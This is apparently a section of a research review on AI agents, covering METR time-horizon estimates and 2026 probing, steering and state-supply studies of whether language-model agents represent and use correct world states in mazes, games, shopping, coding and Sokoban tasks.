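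The growth trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the length of the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

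METR's results also bear on whether random slips cause most failures. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every run, all six results would agree on only about 3% of the tasks, but they agreed on about two thirds. Many of its failures therefore came from something about the particular task, such as a skill the model lacked. Slips could still explain part of this pattern, because tasks that take a person equally long may differ in how many error-prone steps they involve for a model.

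Tasks without a checkable answer are still harder for models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Time horizons also seem to be shorter on everyday work than on METR's self-contained tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents completed an estimated 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

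## Do agents hold a correct picture of their surroundings while they act?

In 2026, several groups used probes to find out what agents' vectors contain when the agents make mistakes. The agents navigate mazes, shop online, play games against opponents and repair software, and nearly all run on open models.

### Reading a map from an agent

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, as it crossed grids of 7×7 to 15×15 cells. A program redraws the grid after each move, and the prompt shows the whole current grid at every step, so the model has nothing to remember. Each cell has one symbol, which marks a wall, open floor, the goal or the agent. The model reasons briefly in writing, then names one move.

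The researchers trained a probe to identify the contents of any cell from the residual stream at the last three tokens of the prompt, before the model starts to reason. A nonlinear probe classified about 70% of cells correctly. It found most of the agent and goal cells but also gave those labels to neighboring cells, and it was worse at walls. The cell it rated most likely to contain the agent or the goal was on average less than two steps from the true one, even in the largest grids.

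A linear probe classified only 39.1% of cells correctly on 11×11 grids, compared with 75.7% for the nonlinear one, and Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the map nonlinearly. The design of the probe is enough to explain this result. Its input is the model's vector $h$ together with the coordinates $(x, y)$ of the cell in question, so a linear version gives each label $c$ the score

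$$w_c \cdot h + a_c x + b_c y + d_c.$$

The term $w_c \cdot h$ is the same for every cell in the grid, so the probe can't use the vector to identify which cell holds the goal, regardless of how the model stores the map.

In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) instead used linear probes with separate weights for each cell. On 5×5 grids, the probes for GPT-OSS-20B and two Qwen2.5 models correctly labeled 96% to 98% of cells as free, blocked or not yet seen, and got all 25 cells right in 72% to 80% of cases. Guessing the most common label for each position would get about 61% of cells right but never a whole map. The smaller grids and a different prompt probably account for some of the improvement.

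### Do the agent's moves fit its map?

A move that is bad on the real grid can still make sense on the map the agent represents. To test this, Arghal and colleagues worked out the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the agent's moves. On average, 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were suboptimal on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that an inaccurate map accounts for a substantial share of the failures.

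However, the agent's moves fit the real grid slightly better than the decoded map, with about 87% of them optimal on the real grid. Moves that looked wrong on the decoded map were usually right on the real grid (61% to 87% of the time, depending on the grid's size), so the model must have used information that the probe missed. An imprecise map will also match some bad moves by chance, because shifting the agent or the goal by one cell changes which moves are best.

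Patching gives further reason to doubt that the model uses the map the probe found. The researchers moved the agent or the goal in a second grid and copied vectors from that run into the original run. Patching a single layer never changed the move in 456 runs. Patching every layer at once could change it, but only at the tokens of the grid or right before the answer. The probe had read the map elsewhere, at the end of the prompt. The model can look up any cell in the drawing of the grid, so it may not need that map.

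That map also fades as the model reasons, with the probe's accuracy falling from 75% before the written reasoning to 60% after it. The researchers then trained a small transformer to predict the agent's coming moves from the same vectors. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time using vectors from before the reasoning and 66.5% using those from after. The earlier vectors worked better for sequences of five or more moves, but even with them, the transformer got the first five all right only 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would be right about 0.1% of the time, but it is a weak baseline because a path often continues in one direction for several steps. Overall, reasoning replaces information about the layout and the longer route with information about the next move.

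### A key without a door

Arghal and colleagues also tested subgoals. In one kind of grid, a locked door blocks the way and the agent must first fetch a key. The agent reached the goal in all 100 runs, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. The prompt made this easier by including the rule that the key comes first and, at each step, whether the agent was carrying it. The agent therefore only had to follow the subgoal, without discovering it or keeping track of its progress.

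When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were toward the key. In another test, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The agent collected the key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than on the same grids without a key (71.4% against 75.5%).

An agent with a perfect map can still fetch a key it doesn't need. Fetching the key is possible and doesn't undo anything that later steps need. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from text about games to associate keys with progress, and that this association sometimes outweighs the goal in the prompt.

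### Walking in circles with a correct map

In Luo and colleagues' grids, the agent sees only the four cells next to it and has 24 moves to reach the goal. Qwen2.5-7B succeeded on 12.6% of 1,400 maps, GPT-OSS-20B on 54.6% and Qwen2.5-32B on 58.1%. The agent looped between two actions, such as left and right, in 81% of runs with Qwen2.5-7B, 33% with GPT-OSS-20B and 42% with Qwen2.5-32B.

The map readout was accurate, so Luo and colleagues tested whether the models also represented which move was best. They defined the value of a move $a$ in state $s$ as

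$$V(s, a) = -d(s_a, g),$$

where $s_a$ is the cell the move leads to, $g$ is the goal, and $d$ is the length of the shortest path on the map so far, with unseen cells treated as free.

In one example, an agent at [1,1] is trying to reach a goal at [1,4] and has just discovered an obstacle in its way at [1,2]. The goal is four moves away from the cell on the agent's left or right, but six from the cell behind it, because the agent would have to come back and go around the obstacle. Adding the horizontal and vertical distances gives four for all three cells, so a probe needs information about the obstacle to rank the moves to these cells correctly.

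A linear probe on the last token of the prompt ranked the best move first in nearly every state, but the agents often chose a different move. The table also covers WebShop, a simulated online store where an agent searches and clicks to find a product that matches a request.

| | Both right | Only agent right | Only probe right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6% | 1.8% | 58.3% | 0.3% |
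| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 0.1% | 37.5% | 0.2% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0% | 0.2% | 34.2% | 1.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.4% | 8.3% | 43.9% | 7.4% |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5% | 12.7% | 39.8% | 5.0% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 40.4% | 9.5% | 39.8% | 10.3% |

In the grid, the striking contrast between the two middle columns follows from the probe's accuracy. A probe that is right in at least 98% of states will be right in nearly all the states where the agent makes a mistake. The accuracy itself is the informative result, if it reflects something the model worked out.

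WebShop has no map to compute values from, so the researchers estimated the value of clicking on a product by running the same model from that point 40 times and averaging the final rewards. The probe picked the better of two products about 80% of the time, while the agents did so only about half the time. Some of these errors may have made little difference to the reward, because two products can be almost equally good and 40 runs give a noisy estimate.

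### Did the model work out the better move?

Luo and colleagues describe their agents as representing the value of each move without reliably using it. This description needs qualifying for the map itself, because a program outside the model lists every cell the agent has seen and writes the list into each prompt, along with an instruction not to reconstruct the map from the dialogue. The accurate readout therefore shows that the model gathers the listed cells into one vector, but not that it kept track of them from step to step.

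This still rules out one explanation of the loops, that the agents had lost track of the obstacles. The prompt gave them a correct map, and the information in it reached the last token before their answer.

The evidence about values is weaker, because the probe may have done part of the calculation. Although a linear probe can't find shortest paths in general, on a 5×5 grid it might rank most moves correctly using a weighted sum of the goal's direction and the neighboring obstacles, all of which are in the prompt. Luo and colleagues' probe clearly beat a simple baseline, the sum of horizontal and vertical distances, when the agent had to take a detour. Training the same kind of probe directly on the coordinates in the prompt would be a stricter test.

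If the model itself ranked the moves, it had the right information but didn't use it, whereas if only the probe ranked them, the model had a correct map but planned badly.

### Steering the agent toward the better move

Luo and colleagues then edited the models' vectors to make the agents choose the move that the probe preferred. Editing along the probe's own direction had little consistent effect. They had more success with directions that they learned from natural changes in the vectors. For the grid, they compared pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one cell was free or blocked, and fitted a matrix $B$ that predicts the change in the vector, $\Delta h$, from the change in the decoded values, $\Delta v$:

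$$B = \arg\min_B \sum_i \lVert \Delta h_i - B \Delta v_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert B \rVert^2.$$

The last term keeps the weights small. To increase the model's preference for a move, the researchers chose a change in value $\delta v$ and added $B\,\delta v$ to the vector. In the later layers, this shifted the preference more reliably than random edits of the same size did.

A controller combines the two parts. The probe picks a move, and the edit pushes the model toward it. The table compares runs with and without the controller.

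| Model | Grid success | Grid runs with a loop | WebShop reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% → 30% | 85% → 64% | 0.473 → 0.501 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58% → 64% | 43% → 38% | 0.417 → 0.458 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 59% → 68% | 41% → 32% | 0.358 → 0.452 |

The grid tests used 100 maps, so the gain for GPT-OSS-20B is six more successes. An agent that always followed such an accurate probe should reach the goal on most maps, yet the steered Qwen2.5-7B still failed on 70% of them. The edits can improve some choices, but most of the gap between the probe's accuracy and the agent's performance remains.

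The gains also don't show whether the model itself worked out the values, because the controller only needs some way to pick the better move, and an ordinary route-finding program could do that as well as a probe.

### Beliefs about an opponent

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tests models on facts that the prompt never states. In the simplest game, two players each choose A or B each round. The prompt gives the payoffs and the history of play, and the model has to infer how often its opponent plays A. The other games are a form of poker, where the opponents' cards are hidden, and The Chameleon, where players exchange one-word clues to find the player who doesn't know the secret word.

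The researchers use a linear probe to recover information from the model, which they call its "internal belief", and compare this with the belief the model states when asked. The internal belief was more accurate for four of five hidden facts in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS-20B. The exception was the secret word, for which they couldn't train an ordinary probe. The comparison favors the probes because they learned from hundreds or thousands of labeled games, while the models answered without practice.

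Sobotka and colleagues also ran the stricter control, training a linear predictor on the observable facts of the game instead of the model's vectors. It did no better than chance at identifying the opponent's type or the game's equilibrium (the pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating). The probes on the model's vectors did well above chance, so the model must have done some of the inference for these facts. The control did almost as well as the probe on the opponent's strategy, since counting is enough to estimate how often the opponent plays A.

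These beliefs became less reliable as a game went on. Suppose one type of opponent plays A 28% of the time and another 63%, and both seem equally likely at first. After the opponent plays A, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the second type by 0.63/0.28 = 2.25, which raises its probability from 50% to 69%. The researchers compared the actual change in the model's belief with the correct change on a logarithmic scale. Llama's internal beliefs changed by about the right amount early in the game, but too little later. A change half as large as the correct one on this scale would multiply the odds by only 1.5 and raise the probability to 60%. The correlation between actual and correct changes also fell to less than half its initial value by round 10, and by the third turn in the other two games.

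An agent whose picture of the situation drifts like this will respond too slowly to new evidence, even though the whole history is in its prompt. In Llama, the opponent's first and latest moves were the easiest to decode and those in the middle were the hardest. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a similar pattern in long lists, where the middle positions were blurred.

### What better use of a belief would be worth

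Sobotka and colleagues measured how well the models used their beliefs by calculating the best action given each model's decoded estimate of the opponent's strategy. Switching to that action would have raised the expected payoff in about 95% of the simple games. This figure includes very small gains, because a model that gives even a little probability to the worse action earns slightly less on average. But the conclusion held when counting only each model's most likely action, and the average loss was large. Llama closed only 34.4% of the gap between random and optimal play, and acting on its decoded belief would have closed nearly all of the rest.

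This result depends on the opponent's strategy, which a simple predictor can also estimate from the history, so the probe may have computed part of the estimate itself. Sobotka and colleagues found a similar gap between the models' actions and their stated beliefs, which don't involve a probe. A model that reports roughly how its opponent plays but then fails to choose the better reply is the clearest case here of a model not using information it has.

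Some of the loss came from a preference for the letter A. Llama often gave the better action a probability above 0.9 when it was labeled A, but a much lower probability when it was labeled B, even if the decoded belief clearly favored B. When the researchers changed the order of the options, Llama still preferred the letter A. A preference like this can lead an agent to choose the wrong action for reasons unrelated to the world state.

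Steering along the probe's direction moved the models' choices toward the intended ones in around 70% of the simple games, where chance is 50%. For GPT-OSS-20B in poker, steering worked no better than chance. As with the grid, a weak effect could mean that the model hardly uses the belief or that the edit missed the part of the vector that the model does use.

An agent can also act well when probes recover little about the state. In one version of the game, the two possible opponent types differed only in their payoffs, and probes identified the type less accurately than in any other version. Yet Llama chose the best action 94% of the time, more often than when the prompt directly described each type's strategy. The researchers suggest that it may have responded to the opponent's past moves without identifying the type. A probe's failure to recover the state is therefore poor evidence that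 the agent's next step will be wrong.

### Examples that make a model use what it represents

A cleaner test holds the representation fixed and changes how much the model uses it. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, using a grid that the model never saw. They put the name of a fruit at each point and gave the model a list of fruits from a random walk between neighboring points. The prompt then gave example pairs in which the second fruit was always two steps to the right of the first, and asked for the partner of a new fruit.

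Models usually failed at this, but they did better when the prompt began with complete solved examples. Each example had its own walk and a new arrangement of the fruits, so it gave no information about where the fruits were in the final question. Even without examples, a linear probe could identify which fruits in the question were neighbors, and it did about equally well with 32 examples. The improvement therefore didn't come from a better map of where the fruits were.

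To measure how much the models relied on the map, Matsutani and colleagues erased the directions that the probe used:

$$h \leftarrow h - \Pi(h - \bar{h}),$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average vector over all the fruits and $\Pi$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies along those directions. After the edit, the fruits no longer differ in that part. The researchers also erased the same number of unrelated directions as a control. Erasing the map lowered the probability of the right answer more than the control did, and this difference was larger when the prompt contained solved examples. In the middle and later layers, the models also paid relatively more attention to the walk and less to the pairs of fruits.

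This is better evidence that a model can hold a representation without using it than a mismatch between a probe and an action, because the same map became more important to the answer without becoming more accurate. The researchers caution that the examples also help in other ways, such as teaching the model to rule out some of the fruits. Solved examples also improved results on visual puzzles, website tasks and Othello moves, but the researchers ran the erasure tests only on the fruit maps. Those maps never change, so the experiment didn't test whether the model updates them.

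### Probes of coding agents

The most realistic agents in this group repair software. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) collected 22,714 runs of two open models on 1,231 programming tasks. The median run had 52 steps. After every edit, the researchers checked whether the program could be parsed, whether it passed all its tests, whether it failed fewer tests than at the start, and whether it failed any test that used to pass. They then trained a linear probe to predict each result from the model's vectors.

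A probe's AUC is the probability that it gives a higher score to a random positive case than to a random negative one, so chance is 0.5. For passing all the tests, AUC reached 0.83 with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 0.73 with Laguna-XS.2. For broken tests, it reached 0.75 with Laguna on the harder of two sets of tasks. The probe for broken tests comes close to measuring plan consistency, because an edit that breaks a working feature is like a step that undoes a condition the rest of a plan needs.

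Probes trained on randomly shuffled answers scored 0.50, so the real probes didn't succeed just because they were flexible. But it is still unclear where their information comes from. An agent runs its own tests as it works, so a probe could pick up results already in the transcript. A probe could also detect that a task is easy, which would help it predict success without any information about the code.

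The same concerns apply to the paper's more surprising claim that the vectors predict the results of edits up to about 25 steps ahead. With Laguna, the score for predicting whether the program passes the tests fell from about 0.77 for the current program to 0.55 for the one 25 steps later on one set of tasks, and from 0.82 to 0.65 on the other. The median run contained only two edits, so the program 25 steps later was often the same one, and a probe that reads the present state would seem to predict the future. On the second set, the score was still about 0.60 at 50 steps, which might reflect how hard the task was.

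Silva and colleagues do not claim that the agents use this information when they choose an edit, and they leave steering to future work. A coding agent may submit broken code while its vectors contain some sign that the code is broken, but with an AUC of 0.83 or less, that sign is often misleading.

### Reasoning and frontier models

Most of the agents in these studies are small by current standards, and many had to answer without reasoning first. Luo and colleagues told their models to return a single line with no explanation, and the Qwen2.5 models have no separate reasoning mode. GPT-OSS-20B reasoned briefly, but the probes read its vectors before that reasoning began. It may have ranked the moves correctly at that point and then chosen a worse one after reasoning, in which case the error came from its reasoning rather than a lack of access to the map.

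Sobotka and colleagues couldn't probe closed models, so they compared those models' stated beliefs with their actions. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing first, stated much more accurate beliefs in nearly all the tests. Their beliefs also drifted more slowly, and their preference for particular letters mostly disappeared. Even without written reasoning, GPT-5.4 mini nearly closed the gap between belief and action when it had two options. Acting on its stated belief would have improved its payoff in only 8.5% of those games, compared with 28.1% of games with three options.

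Mazes were harder. Arghal and colleagues hid each cell of their grids until it came into the agent's view, then kept it visible. GPT-OSS-20B backtracked needlessly, walked into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen, and more reasoning didn't help. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model in late 2025, avoided the walls but also backtracked and went toward known dead ends. Its written reasoning was mostly about its current position and contained little about earlier moves, although the full history was in the prompt.

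## Does giving an agent the correct state make its subgoals consistent?

An agent that misreads its surroundings may fail for some other reason. A hard level can cause both misreadings and bad plans, so the two will often occur together even if neither causes the other. A more direct test is to add to what the agent knows about the state while keeping the model, the goal and the situation the same. If its subgoals improve, the added information caused the improvement.

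Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues (2026), in *LUMINA*, used this method to compare the value of knowing the state with the value of a plan. At each step, a program could add the true state to the agent's prompt, add a hint for the next step of an optimal plan, or do both. When it added the state, it could also delete the earlier history. The benefit of knowing the state is

$$\Delta_{\text{state}} = J(h \oplus s) - J(h),$$

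where $J$ is the success rate, $h$ is the history, and $h \oplus s$ is the history with the true state added.

In one test, the agent shortens a list by removing one item at a time, from left to right. To turn [7, 3, 9, 4] into [3, 4], it must first remove the 7 at position 0, which moves the 9 from position 2 to position 1. An agent that missed this update would remove the 4, which is now at position 2, and couldn't put it back.

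The results for Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters depended on the task. The true state helped most in a tree search, where the agent has to remember which branches it hasn't explored. It made little difference on a grid, where plan hints did help. For the list, deleting the history helped most. Larger models tended to gain more from the true state, while the benefit of plan hints hardly varied with size. The comparison isn't quite even, because a plan hint nearly gives the next action, whereas a model given the state still has to choose one.

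### Two models looking at one board

In *Consistent Plan-Act*, Li and colleagues tested how state errors affect subgoals when one model (the planner) sets the subgoals and another (the actor) makes the moves. They ran 16 pairs of models on 200 Sokoban levels and 150 levels of MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds with keys, doors and obstacles. Each pair made eight attempts at every level.

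Both models also report the state in a fixed format. For Sokoban, they give the number of boxes, targets and boxes on targets, and the contents of the four cells around the player. For MiniGrid, they give the number of visible keys, the contents of the cell ahead, and the number of locked, closed and open doors. A program compares the two reports on the same image before either model has seen the other's. If $v_P[f]$ and $v_A[f]$ are the planner's and actor's values for field $f$, the program computes

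$$d = \mathbf{1}[\exists f : v_P[f] \neq v_A[f]],$$

so a single differing field counts as a mismatch. This doesn't require the true state, but it also can't detect an error that both models make.

In one Sokoban run, the planner correctly identified a box directly above the player and gave the actor a sound subgoal, which was to move left and then up so that the player would stand beside the box. The actor misidentified the cell above as empty floor and moved up first, which pushed the box against a wall.

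### How telling is a mismatch in 85% of failures?

Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol sort the failed runs by cause. It found at least one mismatch in 85.0% of them and an actor that didn't pursue its subgoal in 31.1%, with some overlap. It attributed only 8.4% to weak planning or execution, but it could use that label only when it found neither of the other problems. A run with a bad plan and one mismatch would count as a mismatch, so 8.4% is a minimum for how often weak planning or execution contributed.

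The 85% is also less striking than it looks, because a single mismatch is enough for a run to count. If the planner and actor disagree independently with probability $p$ at each handoff, the chance of at least one mismatch in $n$ handoffs is $1-(1-p)^n$. Two copies of Claude Opus 5 disagreed the least of any pair, at 26.5% of handoffs. At that rate, 84% of runs with six handoffs would contain a mismatch, whether or not they succeeded.

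Li and colleagues don't report the same figure for successful runs, which we would need to interpret the 85%. The closest figure they report is that 82.9% of runs in which the actor followed every subgoal had at least one mismatch, but those runs include both successes and failures. Successful runs almost certainly contain some mismatches, since the two copies of Opus 5 succeeded in 86.3% of their runs. Their mismatches could all be in failed runs only if those runs had more than twice as many handoffs as the successful ones and a mismatch at every handoff.

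### Misreading the board

Every fact in the reports is visible in the current image, so a wrong report doesn't mean the model forgot something. MiniGrid doesn't draw a key that the agent is carrying, and the reports leave carried keys out. The reports therefore can't be used to detect when an agent searches for a key it already has.

To find out how much of the problem was visual, Li and colleagues replaced the images with text descriptions of the same boards.

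| Planner and actor | Mismatch with images | Mismatch with text | Success with images | Success with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, both roles | 26.5% | 9.6% | 86.3% | 95.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 64.0% | 11.6% | 33.2% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, both roles | 41.6% | 2.5% | 71.8% | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra | 61.9% | 9.4% | 47.2% | 78.8% |
| Kimi K3, both roles | 44.0% | 41.2% | 23.4% | 42.1% |
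| Qwen3-VL-32B, both roles | 84.2% | 89.8% | 8.7% | 20.8% |

Most of the mismatches in the Claude and GPT pairs disappeared with text, so misperception must have caused those. Kimi K3 and Qwen3-VL-32B also succeeded more often with text, although their mismatch rates hardly fell or even rose. Text must have helped them in ways the mismatch rate doesn't capture.

Much of the disagreement also has little to do with having two roles, and an agent working alone would have the same trouble reading an image consistently. When Li and colleagues repeatedly gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same image in the same role, its reports differed in 35.4% of comparisons as planner and 41.5% as actor, only slightly less than the 46.4% across the two roles. For Opus 5 the gap was wider, at 25.8% and 29.1% within roles and 50.3% across them.

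### Supplying the relevant facts

Li and colleagues then took 300 Sokoban positions and gave the actor a subgoal for each, some achievable and some blocked. For each position and subgoal, they varied only the extra information in the prompt. In one condition, Opus 5 supplied the facts relevant to the subgoal. One control used a state report with random values, and another used text of similar length that was irrelevant or described unimportant facts. The correct response was to hand control back to the planner if the subgoal was blocked, or to make a first move that brought the player closer to the subgoal if it was achievable.

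| Actor and subgoal | Nothing added | Random values | Other text | Relevant facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, blocked | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, blocked | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, blocked | 5.0% | 3.0% | 11.4% | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, achievable | 69.9% | 77.5% | 69.7% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, achievable | 39.2% | 58.7% | 41.7% | 90.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, achievable | 32.2% | 29.2% | 35.8% | 80.9% |

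This is the clearest evidence in the paper that information about the state changes how an agent handles a subgoal. The controls rule out the format and length of the added text as explanations for the blocked cases, but not completely for the achievable ones, because random values raised Terra's score by almost 20 points. Perhaps even a wrong report prompts the model to check the cells around the player.

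The relevant facts also do more than correct the state, because Opus 5 chose them to fit the subgoal, and working out which facts matter is part of planning. Telling an actor that a wall blocks its way comes close to telling it that the subgoal is impossible.

Sol rejected only 0.4% of blocked subgoals without help, and misreading alone probably can't explain this. As an actor in the main experiment, it reported every field correctly 45.4% of the time. The fields don't always include the obstacle that blocks a subgoal, but Sol should still have rejected more than 0.4% if it had checked its subgoals against what it saw. It seems to have followed many subgoals even when it had seen enough to doubt them.

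### Supplying the true state for a whole run

In another experiment, the models received the state throughout each run, either from Opus 5's reading of it or directly from the game. The table gives the success rates.

| Planner and actor | No added state | Opus 5's reading | True state |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra | 47.2% | 80.1% | 84.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 | 67.8% | 70.8% | 72.2% |
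| Qwen3-VL-32B and 8B | 2.2% | 35.8% | 32.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, both roles | 2.2% | 10.8% | 22.8% |

For Sol and Terra, the true state also reduced the mismatch rate from 61.9% to 7.3%. Success rose from 47.2% to 84.1%, the paper's most impressive result, but the baseline is doubtful. Li and colleagues describe this as a Sokoban experiment, yet all four values in the first column are identical to their results for Sokoban and MiniGrid combined. On Sokoban alone, Sol and Terra succeeded 75.1% of the time without added state. If the runs with added state were only on Sokoban, the gain is nine points rather than 37. If they covered both games, the 37-point gain is real, but most of it came from switching from images to text, which raised success to 78.8%.

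The last column doesn't depend on the baseline. With the true state, GPT-5.5 reported every field correctly 95.8% of the time, but its runs with Sol still failed more than a quarter of the time. Those failures must have other causes, such as bad planning or facts missing from the report. Qwen3-VL-32B reported every field correctly only 71.6% of the time even with the true state in its prompt, so supplying the state doesn't guarantee that a model's report will match it.

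### Resolving disagreements

In ordinary use, no program can give an agent the true state. Li and colleagues' repair method uses only the two models' reports. When these conflict, the program pauses the game and sends both models the disputed fields and both values, without indicating which is right. The actor looks at the image again and replies, then the planner does the same, for up to three rounds. They stop when every field matches, and the game continues from the actor's last reply.

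Telling Sol and Terra which facts they disagreed on, and letting either revise its report, raised success on MiniGrid from 38.6% to 54.4%. Success was 45.7% when both models were asked to review the position without being told about the conflict, and 46.8% when the conflict was named but only the actor could revise its report. Sampling new answers after a conflict, without feedback, gave 36.1%. The improvement therefore depends on both naming the disputed facts and letting either model revise its report.

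Splitting the work between two models had caused much of the problem. Working alone, Sol solved 54.5% of the MiniGrid tasks, the same as the repaired pair. Opus 5 solved 60.0% alone but only 36.7% with Sonnet 5 as its actor, even with repair. When Sol played both roles, the method raised its score to 62.6%. On OSWorld, a set of desktop computer tasks, the method raised average scores by less than one point over the better of the two ordinary methods.

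Two models can also agree on something false. Li and colleagues checked for this after training models on examples of successful corrections. In Sokoban runs with a trained 32-billion-parameter model in both roles, the share of positions in disagreement fell by 6.1 percentage points after discussion. Agreement on the correct state accounted for 4.8 of those points, and agreement on a wrong state for the other 1.3.

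### Reminders during long tasks

In long tasks, an agent also needs facts that it can no longer observe. *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, describes "behavioral state decay". This happens when information that should guide the agent, such as a requirement, a failed attempt or an unfinished subgoal, stops influencing its decisions, even if it is still in the prompt. For example, an agent may identify a requirement early on and then violate it while fixing an unrelated bug.

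Their remedy is a second model, the memory agent, which runs at every step without changing the acting agent:

1. It reads the task, the last eight messages and its own memory bank.
2. It adds, updates or deletes entries in the bank. Some hold stable facts and requirements, and others record what the acting agent tried and what happened. The bank also has private notes on progress that the acting agent never sees.
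3. It either writes a short reminder for the acting agent's next step or stays silent.

In one airline task, a customer claimed to have Gold status, but the airline's records listed them as a regular member. Without a reminder, the agent paid compensation based on the claim. When the memory agent was added, it reminded the agent to rely on the verified record.

Wu and colleagues tested the system on command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company in τ²-Bench. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the reminders. The Decoder's *Meta AI uses a second AI agent as a memory coach* notes that this model has since had several updates.

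| Test | Acting agent | Alone | With reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (85 tasks) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.6% | 45.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (85 tasks) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.5% | 45.9% |
| τ²-Bench (278 tasks) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.0% | 61.8% |
| τ²-Bench (278 tasks) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.2% | 68.7% |

Sonnet's gains are hard to interpret because a stronger model monitored its work at every step, and some of the benefit may have come from that model's better judgment. The tests in which Opus reminded another copy of itself avoid this problem, but the gains were only two tasks on Terminal-Bench and seven on τ²-Bench, small enough that they could be due to chance.

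Wu and colleagues also removed parts of the system in tests on τ²-Bench with Sonnet. The first column of results counts every task equally, and the second gives the three businesses equal weight.

| Version | Average over tasks | Average over businesses |
|---|---|---|
| No memory agent | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| Full system | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Whole memory bank shown at every step | 58.6% | 61.5% |
| Reminder at every step, never silent | 61.5% | 63.5% |
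| Reminders without a memory bank | 60.8% | 61.0% |

Over all tasks, the full system gained 6.2 points, and reminders from a model with no memory bank gained 5.8. Much of the improvement therefore didn't require a record of earlier steps and could have come from a second opinion. The bank may matter more in the airline tasks, where the success rate was 68% without reminders, 62% with reminders but no bank, and 78% with the full system. But there are only 50 airline tasks, so these differences amount to three fewer successes and five more than without reminders.

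Reminders can also worsen an agent's performance. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, used as the memory agent without special training, made a larger acting agent slightly worse. After training, it raised that agent's success rate on Terminal-Bench from 37.6% to 41.1%.

### What a successful reminder can't tell us

An agent's improvement after a reminder, as after any supplied fact, doesn't show whether it had lost track of the state or just wasn't using it. The reminder may also have restored an instruction. For example, when the memory agent points out that airline policy forbids changes to a basic-economy ticket, it supplies a rule rather than a fact about what has happened so far.

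In Wu and colleagues' examples, the memory agent reminded the agent it assisted of rules, facts about the computer system, failed commands, the causes of bugs, and which customer, order or subgoal that agent was working on. Wu and colleagues don't report how much each kind of reminder contributed. Testing reminders about the current state separately from reminders about rules would help distinguish failures caused by losing track of the state from failures caused by forgetting instructions.

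An accurate reminder of the state may also not be enough. In Mouseli and Moayedi's file system, a correct table of every lock helped much less than the model's own reasoning. An agent that benefits little from correct facts may still have a state problem if it needs to reason about those facts before it can use them.

### Keeping the state in a record

Sometimes an agent has clearly lost the state. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that when the context window resets, the agent loses the working details of a task, such as open files and partial plans, unless the program around it has saved them.

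Many memory systems save an agent's history as separate entries and retrieve those that most resemble the current question. Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Organization*, argue that this breaks up the chain of decisions that produced the present state. In one of their examples, a shopping task, each purchase must go with the earlier ones. The agent has bought something gold, but two memory systems fail to retrieve that detail, so the agent picks an incompatible unicorn-themed item instead of a wedding-themed one. The new subgoal therefore conflicts with the result of an earlier one.

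The MAGE system stores the history as a tree. The path from the root to the current step contains summaries of completed subgoals, followed by the most recent actions in full. A model checks each summary against the task and the actions it covers. If the model finds an error, the agent goes back to an earlier point and starts a new branch, which keeps the failed attempt out of the current path.

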